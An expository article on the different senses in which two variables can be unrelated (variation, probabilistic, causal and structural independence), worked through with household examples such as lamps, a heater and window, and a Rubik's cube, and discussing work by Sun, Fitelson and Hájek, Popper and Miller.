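# How variables can be unrelated: logical compatibility, statistical independence and causal separation

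## What are the different ways for two variables to be unrelated?

Two variables are unrelated when, in some specified sense, the value of one makes no difference to the value of the other. At least four senses are in common use: every combination of the two values is possible, one value gives no information about the other, changing one does not change the other, or the two depend on different underlying sources. Statisticians, logicians, philosophers of causation and software engineers have each developed one or more of these ideas, often using the same terms for different ones. This ambiguity also affects claims about artificial intelligence, such as the claim that intelligence and goals are "orthogonal" or that the parts of a neural network are "independent".

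Two variables can be unrelated in one of these four senses but related in another. A pair of lamps in a house, one in the hall and one in the kitchen, is enough to show how the four differ.

### Variables, probabilities and causes

A variable is a function that assigns a value to each possible state of a system. A state of the house specifies everything under consideration: the position of each switch, the condition of the fuses, and whether it is dark outside. The variable H is 1 in every state where the hall lamp is on and 0 in every other state, and K is defined the same way for the kitchen lamp. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) defines non-random variables in this way, on a set of states without probabilities. The range of a variable is the set of values it can take. Here R(H) = {0, 1}, and the joint range R(H,K) contains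 at most four pairs.

Some variables are computed from others, such as H + K, the number of lamps that are on. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gas's temperature, which is a function of the kinetic energies of all the particles. Computed variables can be connected without either of them causing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this pattern. To illustrate it, suppose there is a third lamp on the porch, and the three lamps have nothing to do with each other. Let U be the number of hall and kitchen lamps that are on, and let W be the number of kitchen and porch lamps that are on. If U is 2, the kitchen lamp must be on, so W cannot be 0. U and W are connected only because both counts include the kitchen lamp.

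A joint distribution assigns a probability to each combination of values. Suppose that it is dark half the time and that the residents go by the daylight when they use the switches. Each lamp is on for 90% of the dark hours and 10% of the light ones, and lapses in one room have no connection with lapses in the other. The joint distribution of H and K is then:

| | Kitchen lamp on | Kitchen lamp off |
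|---|---|---|
| Hall lamp on | 41% | 9% |
| Hall lamp off | 9% | 41% |

Conditioning on an event B means keeping only the states in which B holds and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, so P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The kitchen lamp is on 50% of the time overall, but 0.41 / 0.50 = 82% of the time when the hall lamp is on.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For this house, arrows run from daylight to each switch and from each switch to its lamp. No arrow runs between the lamps. Which effects count as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. If it omits the switches, the arrows run from daylight to the lamps.

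An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, someone could disconnect the hall lamp from the house wiring and run it from a battery. In the graph, this removes the arrow into the hall lamp and leaves every other arrow in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a randomised drug trial is meant to do the same thing, because a coin toss replaces factors such as education and insurance that normally influence who takes the drug.

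Observing and intervening can give different answers. A visitor who sees the hall lamp on can infer that it is probably dark, and hence that the kitchen lamp is probably on too. A visitor who forces the hall lamp on with a battery can infer nothing of the kind. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(K = 1 | H = 1) is 82%, but P(K = 1 | do(H = 1)) is still 50%. (This assumes that the residents watch the sky and ignore the lamps.)

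### Four questions about two lamps

With these ideas in place, one can ask four things about the lamps:

1. Can every on/off combination occur? If so, H and K have *variation independence*.
2. Can someone who sees one lamp learn anything about the other? If not, they have *probabilistic independence*, also known as statistical or stochastic independence.
3. Would switching one lamp change the other? If not, in either direction, there is *causal separation* between them.
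4. Do the lamps run on separate circuits? If so, they have *structural independence*.

"Circuit" in the last question must include everything that can vary and that helps determine whether a lamp is on, including the hand on the switch and the reason the hand moved. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly distinguish probabilistic independence, which concerns information, from a notion that concerns whether the same source of randomness influences two variables.

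In the simplest house, the two lamps are unrelated in all four senses. Each lamp has its own switch, fuse and supply, and the resident of each room tosses their own coin every evening to decide whether to turn their lamp on. Small changes to this house make the lamps related in some senses but not others.

Suppose an electrician replaces the two switches with a single changeover switch, which sends current either to the hall or to the kitchen. With this wiring, the lamps can never both be on. Yet intervening on one lamp still wouldn't affect the other. Connecting a battery to the hall lamp, for example, would leave the kitchen lamp as it was. Moving the changeover switch changes both lamps, but that is an intervention on their common cause, not on either lamp.

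With the original wiring restored, the habit of going by the daylight makes the lamps vary together, as the 82% shows, so anyone who sees one lamp learns something about the other. All four combinations are still possible, and forcing one lamp on still doesn't affect the other.

Conversely, a relay can add a causal link that doesn't show up in the statistics. Suppose the coin-tossing residents install a relay, driven by the current in the hall lamp, that reverses the kitchen switch while the hall lamp is on, so that "up" means off and "down" means on. Turning on the hall lamp then always changes the kitchen lamp. But if the kitchen switch is up on exactly half of the evenings, the kitchen lamp is on half the time whether the hall lamp is on or not. Each of the four combinations still has a probability of 25%, so a visitor who only records the lamps could never detect the link. If the kitchen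 switch is instead up on 51% of evenings, the kitchen lamp is on 51% of the time when the hall lamp is off and 49% when it is on. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same arithmetic with two coins and a variable that records whether they differ, and note that the independence depends on the coins being exactly fair.

Finally, suppose the two lamps share a fuse that a surge from the street could blow. The fuse is so reliable that the residents give a blown fuse a probability of zero, though they count it as possible. Every combination of lamp states can still occur, neither lamp gives any information about the other, and neither affects the other. But both depend on the same fuse, so they are not structurally independent.

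| House | Every combination possible? | Does one lamp give information about the other? | Does switching one change the other? | Any common source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate switches, separate coins | Yes | No | No | No |
| Changeover switch | No | Yes | No | Yes, the switch |
| Residents go by the daylight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the daylight |
| Relay, kitchen switch up half the time | Yes | No | Yes, from hall to kitchen | Yes, the hall switch |
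| Common fuse, zero probability of blowing | Yes | No | No | Yes, the fuse |

### What each answer is relative to

None of these answers concerns the two lamps alone. Each presupposes something further, and the answer can change when the presupposition does.

Whether two variables are variation independent depends on which states are counted as possible. In the changeover switch example, the lamps cannot both be on if the set of possible states includes only those in which the house wiring feeds them. If the set also includes states in which somebody has attached a battery, both lamps can be on. Constantinou and Dawid therefore write the set of states in brackets after a statement of variation independence, and the distribution in brackets after a statement of probabilistic independence.

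Whether two variables are probabilistically independent likewise depends on the distribution. In the house where the residents use the lamps according to the daylight, the lamps are far from independent over the whole day. During the dark hours, each lamp is on 90% of the time and both are on 81% of the time, which is 0.9 × 0.9. The lamps are therefore probabilistically independent within those hours, even though the wiring and the residents are the same.

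Causal separation is relative to a causal model's choice of variables and arrows and to the background conditions it holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of a gas grill that leaves out oxygen, so its equations are right only while there is enough oxygen to keep the flame alive. Likewise, the hall lamp affects the kitchen lamp in the relay house only while the kitchen has a working bulb. The choice of variables can also be wrong from the start. Garrabrant (2021) observes in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that the standard methods of causal inference begin with variables somebody has already chosen, and gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from that mistake.

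Structural independence is relative to a factoring of the state space, which means a way of writing the set of states as a product of separate components. Even a very small set can have several. Garrabrant lists exactly four factorings of a set with four elements, and the four on/off combinations of the lamps form such a set. One factoring is trivial and treats the whole combination as a single component. The others each use two components:

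- the hall lamp and the kitchen lamp;
- the hall lamp and whether the two lamps match;
- the kitchen lamp and whether the two lamps match.

All three pairs identify each combination uniquely, so they describe the combinations equally well, but they differ in which variables they make structurally independent. If the components are the two lamps, then the lamps have no source in common. If the components are the hall lamp and whether the lamps match, then the state of the kitchen lamp has to be computed from both, so it shares a source with the hall lamp. The second factoring fits the relay house, where the kitchen switch in effect determines whether the lamps match. The list of four combinations gives no reason to prefer one factoring over another, so the choice has to be based on something else, such as knowledge of the wiring.

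### One vocabulary for four relations

These notions do resemble each other. Constantinou and Dawid call variation independence and stochastic independence "fundamentally different" in their definitions, but hold that both express an intuition of irrelevance, and show that both obey a common set of rules. *Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces* (2025) likewise treats stochastic independence, logical independence and separation as instances of one general kind of relation. There is therefore good reason to use the same vocabulary for these notions, but doing so makes them easy to confuse.

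"Orthogonal" is the most ambiguous term, with a meaning close to each of the four ways of being unrelated. The word comes from geometry, where it means "at right angles". Designers of programming languages call features orthogonal when a programmer can use them in any combination. In statistics, orthogonal variables are usually uncorrelated ones, a weaker condition than probabilistic independence. Software engineers tend to mean something causal. Course notes from Brigham Young University define things as orthogonal if changes in one do not affect the others, such as a database and a user interface. Garrabrant used "orthogonality" for the absence of common factors, which Garrabrant, Wache and others later renamed structural independence.

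"Independent" is also ambiguous, even with a qualifier. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines "causal independence" as probabilistic independence after an intervention on a chosen set of variables. Its first example has two variables that each equal a common cause plus separate noise. They count as causally independent once someone has set the common cause, although they vary together without that intervention. The lamps that follow the daylight would also count as causally independent once someone has set the light level. Causal separation, by contrast, concerns what happens to one lamp after an intervention on the other. "Separate" is ambiguous too, because it can refer to the lamps' circuits, causes or rooms.

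Confusing these kinds of unrelatedness does the most harm when people draw conclusions from evidence. Finding that all four combinations can occur doesn't show how often each one does. A year's record with no correlation between the lamps is only weak evidence that no wire connects them, as the relay example shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to have causation without correlation, in which a cause acts along two paths whose effects exactly cancel. Forcing the hall lamp on and watching the kitchen lamp is a good test of whether the hall lamp affects the kitchen lamp, but neither that test nor an inspection of the wiring would reveal that daylight affects both.

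## Can every combination of values occur?

Two variables are variation independent when every value of one can occur with every value of the other. In symbols, R(X,Y) = R(X) × R(Y), where R denotes the set of possible values and × forms all pairs of a value of X and a value of Y. The definition depends only on which states are possible, so it doesn't require probabilities or causes.

Constantinou and Dawid express variation independence using a conditional range. R(X | Y = y), or R(X | y) for short, is the set of values that X takes in the states where Y has the value y. X and Y are variation independent if R(X | y) = R(X) for every y that can occur, so learning the value of Y never rules out a value of X. This is equivalent to the product form, because both mean that every possible value of X can occur with every possible value of Y.

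### One forbidden combination

Two variables are not variation independent if even one pair of their values is impossible. For example, a room might have a heater with three settings, a window that is either shut or open, and a safety cut-out that stops the heater from running on high while the window is open.

| | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| Heater off | Possible | Possible |
| Heater low | Possible | Possible |
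| Heater high | Possible | Impossible |

The product of the two ranges has six pairs, but the joint range has only five because the heater cannot be on high while the window is open. R(heater | shut) is therefore {off, low, high}, while R(heater | open) is {off, low}. Conditioning on the heater also reveals the restriction, since R(window | high) is just {shut}. Some values still rule out nothing. For example, if the heater is off, the window can be either open or shut.

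The same test applies to continuous quantities. A normal distribution can have any mean together with any positive variance, so its mean and variance are variation independent. If a quantity must lie between 0 and 1 and has mean m, its variance can be at most m(1 − m). The variance can therefore be as high as 0.25 when the mean is 0.5, but only 0.09 when the mean is 0.1, so the mean and variance are not variation independent in this case.

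In the conditional version, X is variation independent of Y given Z if R(X | y, z) = R(X | z) for every pair of values (y, z) that can occur. Constantinou and Dawid prove that this is equivalent to R(X,Y | z) = R(X | z) × R(Y | z) for each possible z. The unconditional definition is the special case in which Z has only one value.

The table above could also describe a room with no cut-out. Suppose that in winter the residents keep the window shut and the heater on low or high, and that in summer they keep the heater off or on low and the window open or shut. High heat never occurs with an open window, but the other five combinations all occur. The heater and the window are still variation independent given the season, because the range in each season is a product, {low, high} × {shut} in winter and {off, low} × {shut, open} in summer.

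Conditioning can also remove variation independence. Two separately wired lamps can be on or off in any combination, but given that exactly one is on, the state of each determines the state of the other.

Dawid (2001), in *Some Variations on Variation Independence*, restates the property using equivalence relations, which sort states into classes. Two states are in the same class of a variable if the variable has the same value in both. X and Y are variation independent if every class of X shares at least one state with every class of Y.

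### Three variables that are free only in pairs

Many staircases have a lamp with one switch at the bottom and another at the top, wired so that flipping either switch changes the lamp. Write 0 or 1 for the position of each switch and for whether the lamp is on, and suppose that the lamp is on when the switches differ. The possible triples (bottom switch, top switch, lamp) are then:

000, 011, 101, 110

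Any two of the three variables are variation independent, because each pair can take all four combinations of values. The three are not jointly variation independent. That would require all eight triples to be possible, but any two variables determine the third, so only four can occur. In the notation above, R(lamp | bottom = 0) is {0, 1}, but R(lamp | bottom = 0, top = 0) is {0}.

Checking variables in pairs therefore cannot establish that every combination of all their values can occur. Software testers face this problem when they choose which combinations of settings to try. To limit the number of tests, they often cover every combination of values for each pair of settings. For three on/off settings, the four triples above do this, but they would miss a fault that occurs only when all three settings are on.

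### Logical independence of events

Logicians and probability theorists apply the same idea to events, such as "the heater is on high". Two events A and B are logically independent if it is possible for both to occur, for only A to occur, for only B to occur, and for neither to occur. This is the same as variation independence between two yes/no variables, one for whether A occurs and one for whether B occurs, provided that each variable can take both values.

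The proviso matters for impossible and certain events. A variable with only one possible value is variation independent of every variable, including itself, because its value never rules out any value of the other. But an impossible event is not logically independent of any event, because the two can never occur together.

Sun (2026), in *Revisiting the logical independence*, extends the definition to families of variables. For each variable in a finite selection from the family, we pick an event about its value that may or may not occur. The family is logically independent if these events can occur together, whichever variables and events we pick. The staircase fails this test because the lamp cannot be on while both switches are at 0.

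Sun then connects possibility with probability by proving that, for any logically independent family of variables, there is a finitely additive measure under which the variables are probabilistically independent. "Finitely additive" means that probabilities add up as usual for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, but perhaps not for an infinite number.

For two variables with finitely many values, the construction takes only multiplication. Remove the cut-out from the heater, so that all six combinations are possible, and choose any probabilities for each variable separately: say 50% off, 30% low and 20% high for the heater, and 60% shut and 40% open for the window. Then give each combination the product of its two probabilities:

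| | Window shut (60%) | Window open (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heater off (50%) | 30% | 20% |
| Heater low (30%) | 18% | 12% |
| Heater high (20%) | 12% | 8% |

The six numbers add up to 100%, and the heater and window are probabilistically independent by construction. With the cut-out in place, the construction fails because it assigns 8% probability to a combination that cannot occur. Other starting numbers would also give that combination a positive probability as long as every value has a positive probability, since the product of two positive numbers is positive.

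Sun proves the converse, that a family is logically independent if, for any such choice of events, some finitely additive measure gives each event a positive probability and makes the events probabilistically independent. The probabilities must be positive because a distribution that puts all its probability on a single state makes any two variables probabilistically independent, even if some combinations of their values are impossible.

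Infinite families of variables need a stronger condition. Suppose the only possible outcomes of an endless series of coin tosses are sequences with finitely many heads. Any finite pattern of heads and tails can still occur, so the tosses are logically independent. But no probability measure that is additive over infinite lists of events can make these tosses both fair and independent. Under such a measure, each sequence would have probability zero. Since all the sequences can be arranged in a list, their probabilities would add up to zero instead of one.

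Sun excludes such cases with a condition the paper calls σ-logical independence, which requires that even an infinite list of events, one for each variable, can occur together. The coin sequences fail this condition because the tosses cannot all land heads. Sun shows that for families that meet it, any choice of distributions for the individual variables can be combined into a true probability measure that makes the variables independent.

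Banach's *On measures in independent fields* (1948) and Marczewski's *Measures in Almost Independent Fields* (1951) connected logical independence with probability measures long before Sun's paper. *From the Editors*, in Marczewski's collected papers, credits him with establishing the relationship between set-theoretic and stochastic independence. Sun cites none of this work and writes that nobody has yet built a bridge between logical independence and probability measures.

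### Is logical independence the better definition?

Sun goes further and argues that logical independence is the better definition of independence, because it is more objective, more natural and easier to judge than the probabilistic one. There is something to be said for this. Logical independence doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities, so people with different beliefs need not disagree about it. (Sun's example is an observer who averages two other people's beliefs about a pair of coins and thereby loses probabilistic independence.)

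Logical independence also avoids an oddity in the usual definition of statistical independence, under which any event with probability zero is independent of itself. No event is logically independent of itself, because it cannot occur without itself. Miller (2018) reports that the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Alan Hájek find the oddity intolerable for events that could happen. In *Declarations of independence*, Fitelson and Hájek (2017) propose a remedy that is still probabilistic, a different theory of conditional probability that follows Karl Popper.

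The main difficulty with Sun's proposal is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable measure exists, not that it describes the system. In the house where the residents go by the daylight, all four combinations of lamps are possible, so the lamps are independent under a distribution that gives each combination 25%. But in the actual distribution, a lit hall lamp raises the probability of a lit kitchen lamp from 50% to 82%. A definition under which these lamps count as independent leaves out the information someone needs to predict one from the other.

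A lemma in *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) shows that logical independence constrains such predictions very little. Suppose someone has already assigned probabilities to some events, including A, and B is logically independent of those events. Then the probability of A does not constrain the probability of A given B, unless A's probability is exactly 0 or 1. For example, if A has a probability of 1%, one can assign 0.99% to A with B, 0.01% to A without B, 0.01% to B without A, and 98.99% to neither. All four combinations are possible, yet learning B raises the probability of A from 1% to 99%.

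The same difficulty affects Sun's versions of the limit theorems, such as the law of large numbers. The classical law implies that the average of independent observations from the same distribution converges to the mean as their number grows, provided that the mean exists. Sun assumes only σ-logical independence and equal ranges instead of probabilistic independence, but then shows only that the averages converge under some measure. Sun proves this by choosing a well-behaved distribution and applying the classical theorem.

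Sun applies this result to the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that averages never settle, and notes that the law holds under a different measure. But changing the measure doesn't change the data, and averages of data from a Cauchy distribution will keep jumping. The theorems therefore don't explain why limit theorems work in practice when their assumptions fail, although Sun hopes they do.

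Logical independence is better seen as a precondition for statistical independence than as a replacement for it. If some combination of values is impossible, no distribution that gives every value a positive probability can make the variables statistically independent. If every combination is possible, statistical independence can be assumed, though the assumption may be false. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (Forré, 2021) also keeps the two notions separate. It develops a general notion of conditional independence for variables that may or may not be random, finds that this captures only special cases of variation independence, and proposes requiring both.

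### What counts as possible

Even the objectivity of logical independence has limits, since the answer depends, as it did with the changeover switch, on which states count as possible. At least four standards are in use:

- **Consistent in logic:** the description of the state contains no contradiction.
- **Allowed by physics:** the laws of nature permit the state.
- **Buildable:** people could produce the state with the materials and techniques they have.
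- **Reachable:** a particular process could arrive at the state.

Every combination of two variables' values may be possible by one standard but not by another. Philosophers of science often compare huge spheres of gold and uranium to distinguish what never happens from what the laws of nature forbid. Suppose a solid sphere is made of either gold or uranium-235 and is either one centimetre or one kilometre across. All four combinations are logically possible. The laws of physics rule out the large uranium sphere, because a bare sphere of uranium-235 more than about 17 centimetres across starts a runaway chain reaction. They allow the large gold sphere, but nobody could build it, because all the gold ever mined would make a sphere less than 30 metres across.

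| Standard | Possible spheres | Are material and size variation independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent in logic | All four | Yes |
| Allowed by physics | All but the large uranium one | No |
| Buildable | Small gold, small uranium | Yes, but size has only one value |
| Reachable in a jeweller's workshop | Small gold | Yes, but both have only one value |

The answer changes from yes to no and back to yes as the standard becomes stricter. It is yes in the last two rows only because ruling out the large spheres leaves a single possible size. If a stricter standard leaves both variables with their full ranges, it cannot change a no to a yes, because every pair it allows is also allowed by the looser standard. A claim of variation independence therefore has to specify both the standard of possibility and the ranges of the variables.

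Some arrangements of a Rubik's cube are buildable but not reachable by turning its faces. Suppose every piece is in its home position, but some of the edges may be flipped. Someone who takes the cube apart can reassemble it with any set of its twelve edges flipped, which gives 4,096 combinations. If they only turn the faces, each edge can still be flipped or unflipped, but they can reach only the 2,048 combinations in which an even number of edges are flipped.

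If taking the cube apart is allowed, whether one particular edge is flipped is therefore variation independent of whether an odd number of the other eleven are flipped, but if only turns are allowed, each determines the other. As on the staircase, any two edges can still have all four combinations of flipped and unflipped, so checking edges in pairs doesn't reveal the restriction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is also a claim about possible combinations. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The strength of this claim depends on which of these standards he uses.

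### Evidence for and against

One correct observation of a combination proves that it is possible, but not that every process can produce it. For example, a Rubik's Cube can be solved except for one flipped edge, but only if someone has taken it apart, because turning the faces can't produce that arrangement.

Failing to see a combination is much weaker evidence than seeing one. If a combination occurs at a rate p in independent trials, the chance of missing it in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. After 3,000 trials without the combination, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 trials would be missed in 3,000 trials about 74% of the time. The bound also applies only under the conditions of the trials. Three thousand winter observations of the heater and window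 would never include an open window, even though the window is often open in summer.

Showing that a combination is impossible requires an argument. For the cube, the argument is that no turn changes whether the number of flipped edges is even or odd. With a suitable convention for what counts as flipped while an edge is away from its home position, each quarter turn of a face flips either no edges or exactly four. The number of flipped edges starts at zero, so it stays even after any sequence of turns, which no amount of scrambling could prove.

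Establishing variation independence takes more work than refuting it. One impossible combination refutes it, but proving it by observation requires seeing every combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as variables are added. Twenty binary variables have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing one per second would take about 12 days. If each trial produced a random combination, with all combinations equally likely, seeing them all would take about 15 million trials on average.

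Checking only pairs takes far fewer tests. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to show all four combinations of values for each of the 190 pairs of the twenty variables. But they leave more than a million joint combinations untried, and the staircase example shows that checking every pair does not establish that every joint combination can occur.

An argument can also show that every combination is possible without anyone observing them all. Suppose twenty switches are wired so that, whatever their positions, a person can flip any one without changing the others. Then any combination can be reached from any other in at most twenty flips, so every combination is possible. But the premise has to hold in every state, not just the one where somebody tested it. In the room with the cut-out, a person can turn the heater up to high without moving the window, but only while the window is shut.

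## Does knowing one variable tell you anything about the other?

Two variables are probabilistically independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other's values unchanged. The usual definition is a product rule. For variables with finitely many values, X and Y are independent if

P(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y)

for every pair of values x and y. Van Camp (2026), in *What is a good notion of independence for choice functions?*, notes that if all the probabilities are positive, this is equivalent to P(X = x | Y = y) = P(X = x), together with the same condition for Y given X. The step from one form to the other is to divide both sides by P(Y = y).

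Conditional independence applies the same rule within each value of a third variable. X and Y are independent given Z if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) × P(y | z) for every z with positive probability. Neither kind of independence implies the other. If residents use the daylight to decide whether to turn on their lamps, the lamps are independent given whether it is dark, but not over the whole day. If separate fair coins set the two switches on the staircase, the switches are independent, but given that the lamp is on, you can work out the position of either switch from the other.

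### Mutual information and correlation

Mutual information measures how far two variables are from being independent:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The sum is over all pairs with positive probability. It is zero if X and Y are independent and positive otherwise. It measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other on average, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. A lamp that is on half the time has one bit of uncertainty. For the lamps that follow the daylight, the mutual information is 0.32 bits, so seeing one lamp removes about a third of the uncertainty about the other.

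Correlation is a narrower measure. It is a rescaled version of the covariance, E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y], where E stands for the average value, and it picks up only the part of a relationship that a straight line can describe. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X²:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| X = 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The average of X is 0. XY equals X³, which also averages 0, so the covariance is zero. But X and Y are far from independent. If they were independent, X = 0 and Y = 0 would occur together with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but they occur together with probability 1/3. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty in Y.

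Independent variables have zero correlation, provided the correlation exists. Zero correlation implies independence only in special cases, such as when both variables have just two values or when they are jointly normal. Uncorrelated variables built from normal ones can still be dependent. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) take three independent standard normal variables, Z, N and M, and set X = Z × N and Y = Z × M. X and Y are uncorrelated, but if X is far from zero then Z probably is too, so Y is also more likely to be far from zero. As a result, the squares of X and Y have a correlation of 0.25.

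### Possible combinations and probable ones

The support of a distribution is the set of combinations that have positive probability. If two finite variables are independent, their joint support is a product set, because any two values that each have positive probability also have a positive probability of occurring together. An empty cell in a table whose rows and columns all have positive totals therefore proves dependence, as in the table for X². *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (2023) uses Holland and Wang's term "regional dependence" for this. It results from the shape of the support alone, regardless of how the probability is spread within it.

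A variable's support can be smaller than its range. If the residents of the room with the safety cut-out never use the high setting, the heater and the window can be probabilistically independent, even though high heat with an open window is impossible.

The lamps that follow the daylight are variation independent but not probabilistically independent. The gap can be wider still, as in this distribution:

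| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

All four combinations occur, so X and Y are variation independent. But guessing that Y equals X is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess made without seeing X. The mutual information is 0.53 bits. In a thousand observations, each of the rarer combinations would occur about 50 times, so a list of the combinations seen would be the same as for two fair coins.

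*Independence (Probabilistic) and Independence (Logical)* (Miller, 2018) cites a result of Popper and Miller that no probability distribution makes all logically independent events probabilistically independent, unless every probability is 0 or 1. Three fair coins provide an example. Let A be "the first and second coins land heads" and B "the second and third coins land heads". Both, either or neither can happen, so A and B are logically independent. If the coins are independent of each other, A and B each have probability 1/4, and they occur together when all three coins land heads, which has probability 1/8. A and B are therefore probabilistically dependent, since independence would require a probability of 1/16.

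### Events of probability zero

A continuous variable, such as a person's exact height, usually has zero probability of taking any single value. The product rule for single values would then reduce to 0 = 0, and every pair of such variables would count as independent. The general definition therefore requires that P(X in A, Y in B) = P(X in A) × P(Y in B) for all sets of values A and B that have probabilities.

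The support also needs a new definition, as the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. *A Simple Necessary Condition For Independence of Real-Valued Random Variables* (2021) proves that, under this definition, the joint support of independent variables is still the product of their separate supports. Two variables must therefore be dependent if their joint support is not such a product. For example, if a point falls uniformly at random in a disc, its horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are dependent because their joint support is a disc rather than a rectangle. A point near the disc's right-hand edge must be close to the middle in height.

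For continuous variables, probabilistic independence doesn't establish that every combination of values is possible, even if every value lies in the support. Suppose two people each pick a number between 0 and 1, uniformly and independently, and the rules make ties impossible. Ties had probability zero anyway, so excluding them changes no probability. The numbers remain independent, and their joint support is still the whole square. But they are not variation independent, since a pick of 0.3 by one person rules out 0.3 for the other.

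The product rule also makes an event with probability zero independent of itself, since 0 = 0 × 0, and likewise an event with probability one, since 1 = 1 × 1. Fitelson and Hájek are willing to accept this for probability one, because learning that such an event has happened cannot raise its probability. They object to it for probability zero, because nothing could be more relevant to an event than its own occurrence.

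Their main example is a machine that produces coins whose chance of landing heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let B be the event that this chance is exactly 0.9. Learning B should raise the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. But B has probability zero, so "heads and B" does too, and heads and B are therefore independent under the product rule. The alternative test, comparing P(heads | B) with P(heads), gives no answer because the standard definition of P(heads | B) divides by P(B), which is zero.

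The standard theory can be partly defended because the bias and the toss are still dependent variables under the product rule, even though these two events count as independent. The chance of heads exceeds 0.9 for 10% of coins, and "above 0.9 and lands heads" has probability 0.095, where independence would require 0.05. But this defence doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular event of probability zero is relevant to another.

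Fitelson and Hájek's remedy is to take conditional probability as basic. In Popper's theory, Pr(A, B), the probability of A given B, is defined for every pair of events, even if B has probability zero, and Pr(A, A) is always 1. They offer two ways to define "A is independent of B":

- A is as probable given B as it is overall.
- A is as probable given B as it is given not-B.

Under both comparisons, every event of probability zero is dependent on itself. An event of probability one is independent of itself under the comparison with the overall probability, but not under the comparison with not-B. Fitelson and Hájek don't choose between the two, and suggest that there may be more than one concept of probabilistic independence.

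Under either definition, one event can be independent of a second even though the second depends on the first. Suppose a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let A be "the number is exactly 1/2" and B be "the number is between 1/4 and 3/4". A has probability zero whether or not B holds, so A is independent of B. But learning A raises the probability of B from 1/2 to 1, so B depends on A.

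Cozman, in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, also recommends defining independence by conditioning when conditional probability is taken as basic, but notes a drawback. In general, such a theory must use probabilities that are only finitely additive.

Miller replies that Popper had already proposed a better definition in 1994, in an appendix that Fitelson and Hájek do not mention. It requires A to be as probable given B as given not-B, and likewise for not-A. The same two conditions must hold with A and B exchanged. This restores symmetry, and no event is independent of itself or of its own negation, whatever its probability. Any events that are independent under this definition also satisfy the product rule.

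Miller concedes that two events can still satisfy Popper's definition when one logically implies the other. For the number between 0 and 1, let A be "the number is not 1/2" and B be "the number is 1/4". B implies A, but A has probability 1 given either B or not-B, and B has probability 0 given either A or not-A, so all four conditions hold. Popper's definition therefore doesn't make probabilistic independence a generalisation of logical independence either.

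All these definitions agree when both events have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so the dispute does not affect most statistical work. It does show, however, that "no information" is not quite the same idea as "the probabilities multiply".

### Averaging and pooling

Fitelson and Hájek also stress that independence is a relation between two events and a probability model. Two events can be independent under each of two models but not under the models' average. In Sun's example of the two coins, one observer gives the first coin a 1/4 probability of landing heads and the second a 3/4 probability. Another observer believes the reverse. Both regard the tosses as independent.

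| | Both heads | Only first heads | Only second heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| Beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| Average | 3/16 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

In the averaged distribution, each coin lands heads with probability 1/2. If the coins were independent, both would land heads with probability 1/4, but the probability is 3/16, so they are not independent.

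Sun counts this against probabilistic independence, but the dependence makes sense for someone who thinks the two observers are equally likely to be right, because each toss is evidence about which one is. If the first coin lands heads, that supports the observer who gave heads a probability of 3/4. The same observer gave heads on the second coin a probability of only 1/4, so the probability that the second coin lands heads falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

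Averaging two distributions can create positive or negative dependence between variables that are independent in each. Cozman recounts an earlier example of Jeffrey's in which one distribution gives each of two variables a probability of 1/3 of being 0, and the other gives each a probability of 2/3. In the average, each variable has a probability of 1/2 of being 0, but the probability that both are 0 is 5/18, which is more than the 1/4 that independence would require. Averaging can also destroy conditional independence, as *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) shows with three variables.

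An exchange in the 1970s and 1980s concerned whether this is a defect in averaging. Robert Laddaga argued that a group's probabilities should preserve any independence on which all its members agree. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, proved that this demand is very restrictive. Suppose there are at least three mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, and the group's probability for each depends only on the members' probabilities for it and is zero whenever all of theirs are zero. Then the only rule that always preserves shared independence is to adopt one member's opinions and ignore everybody else's.

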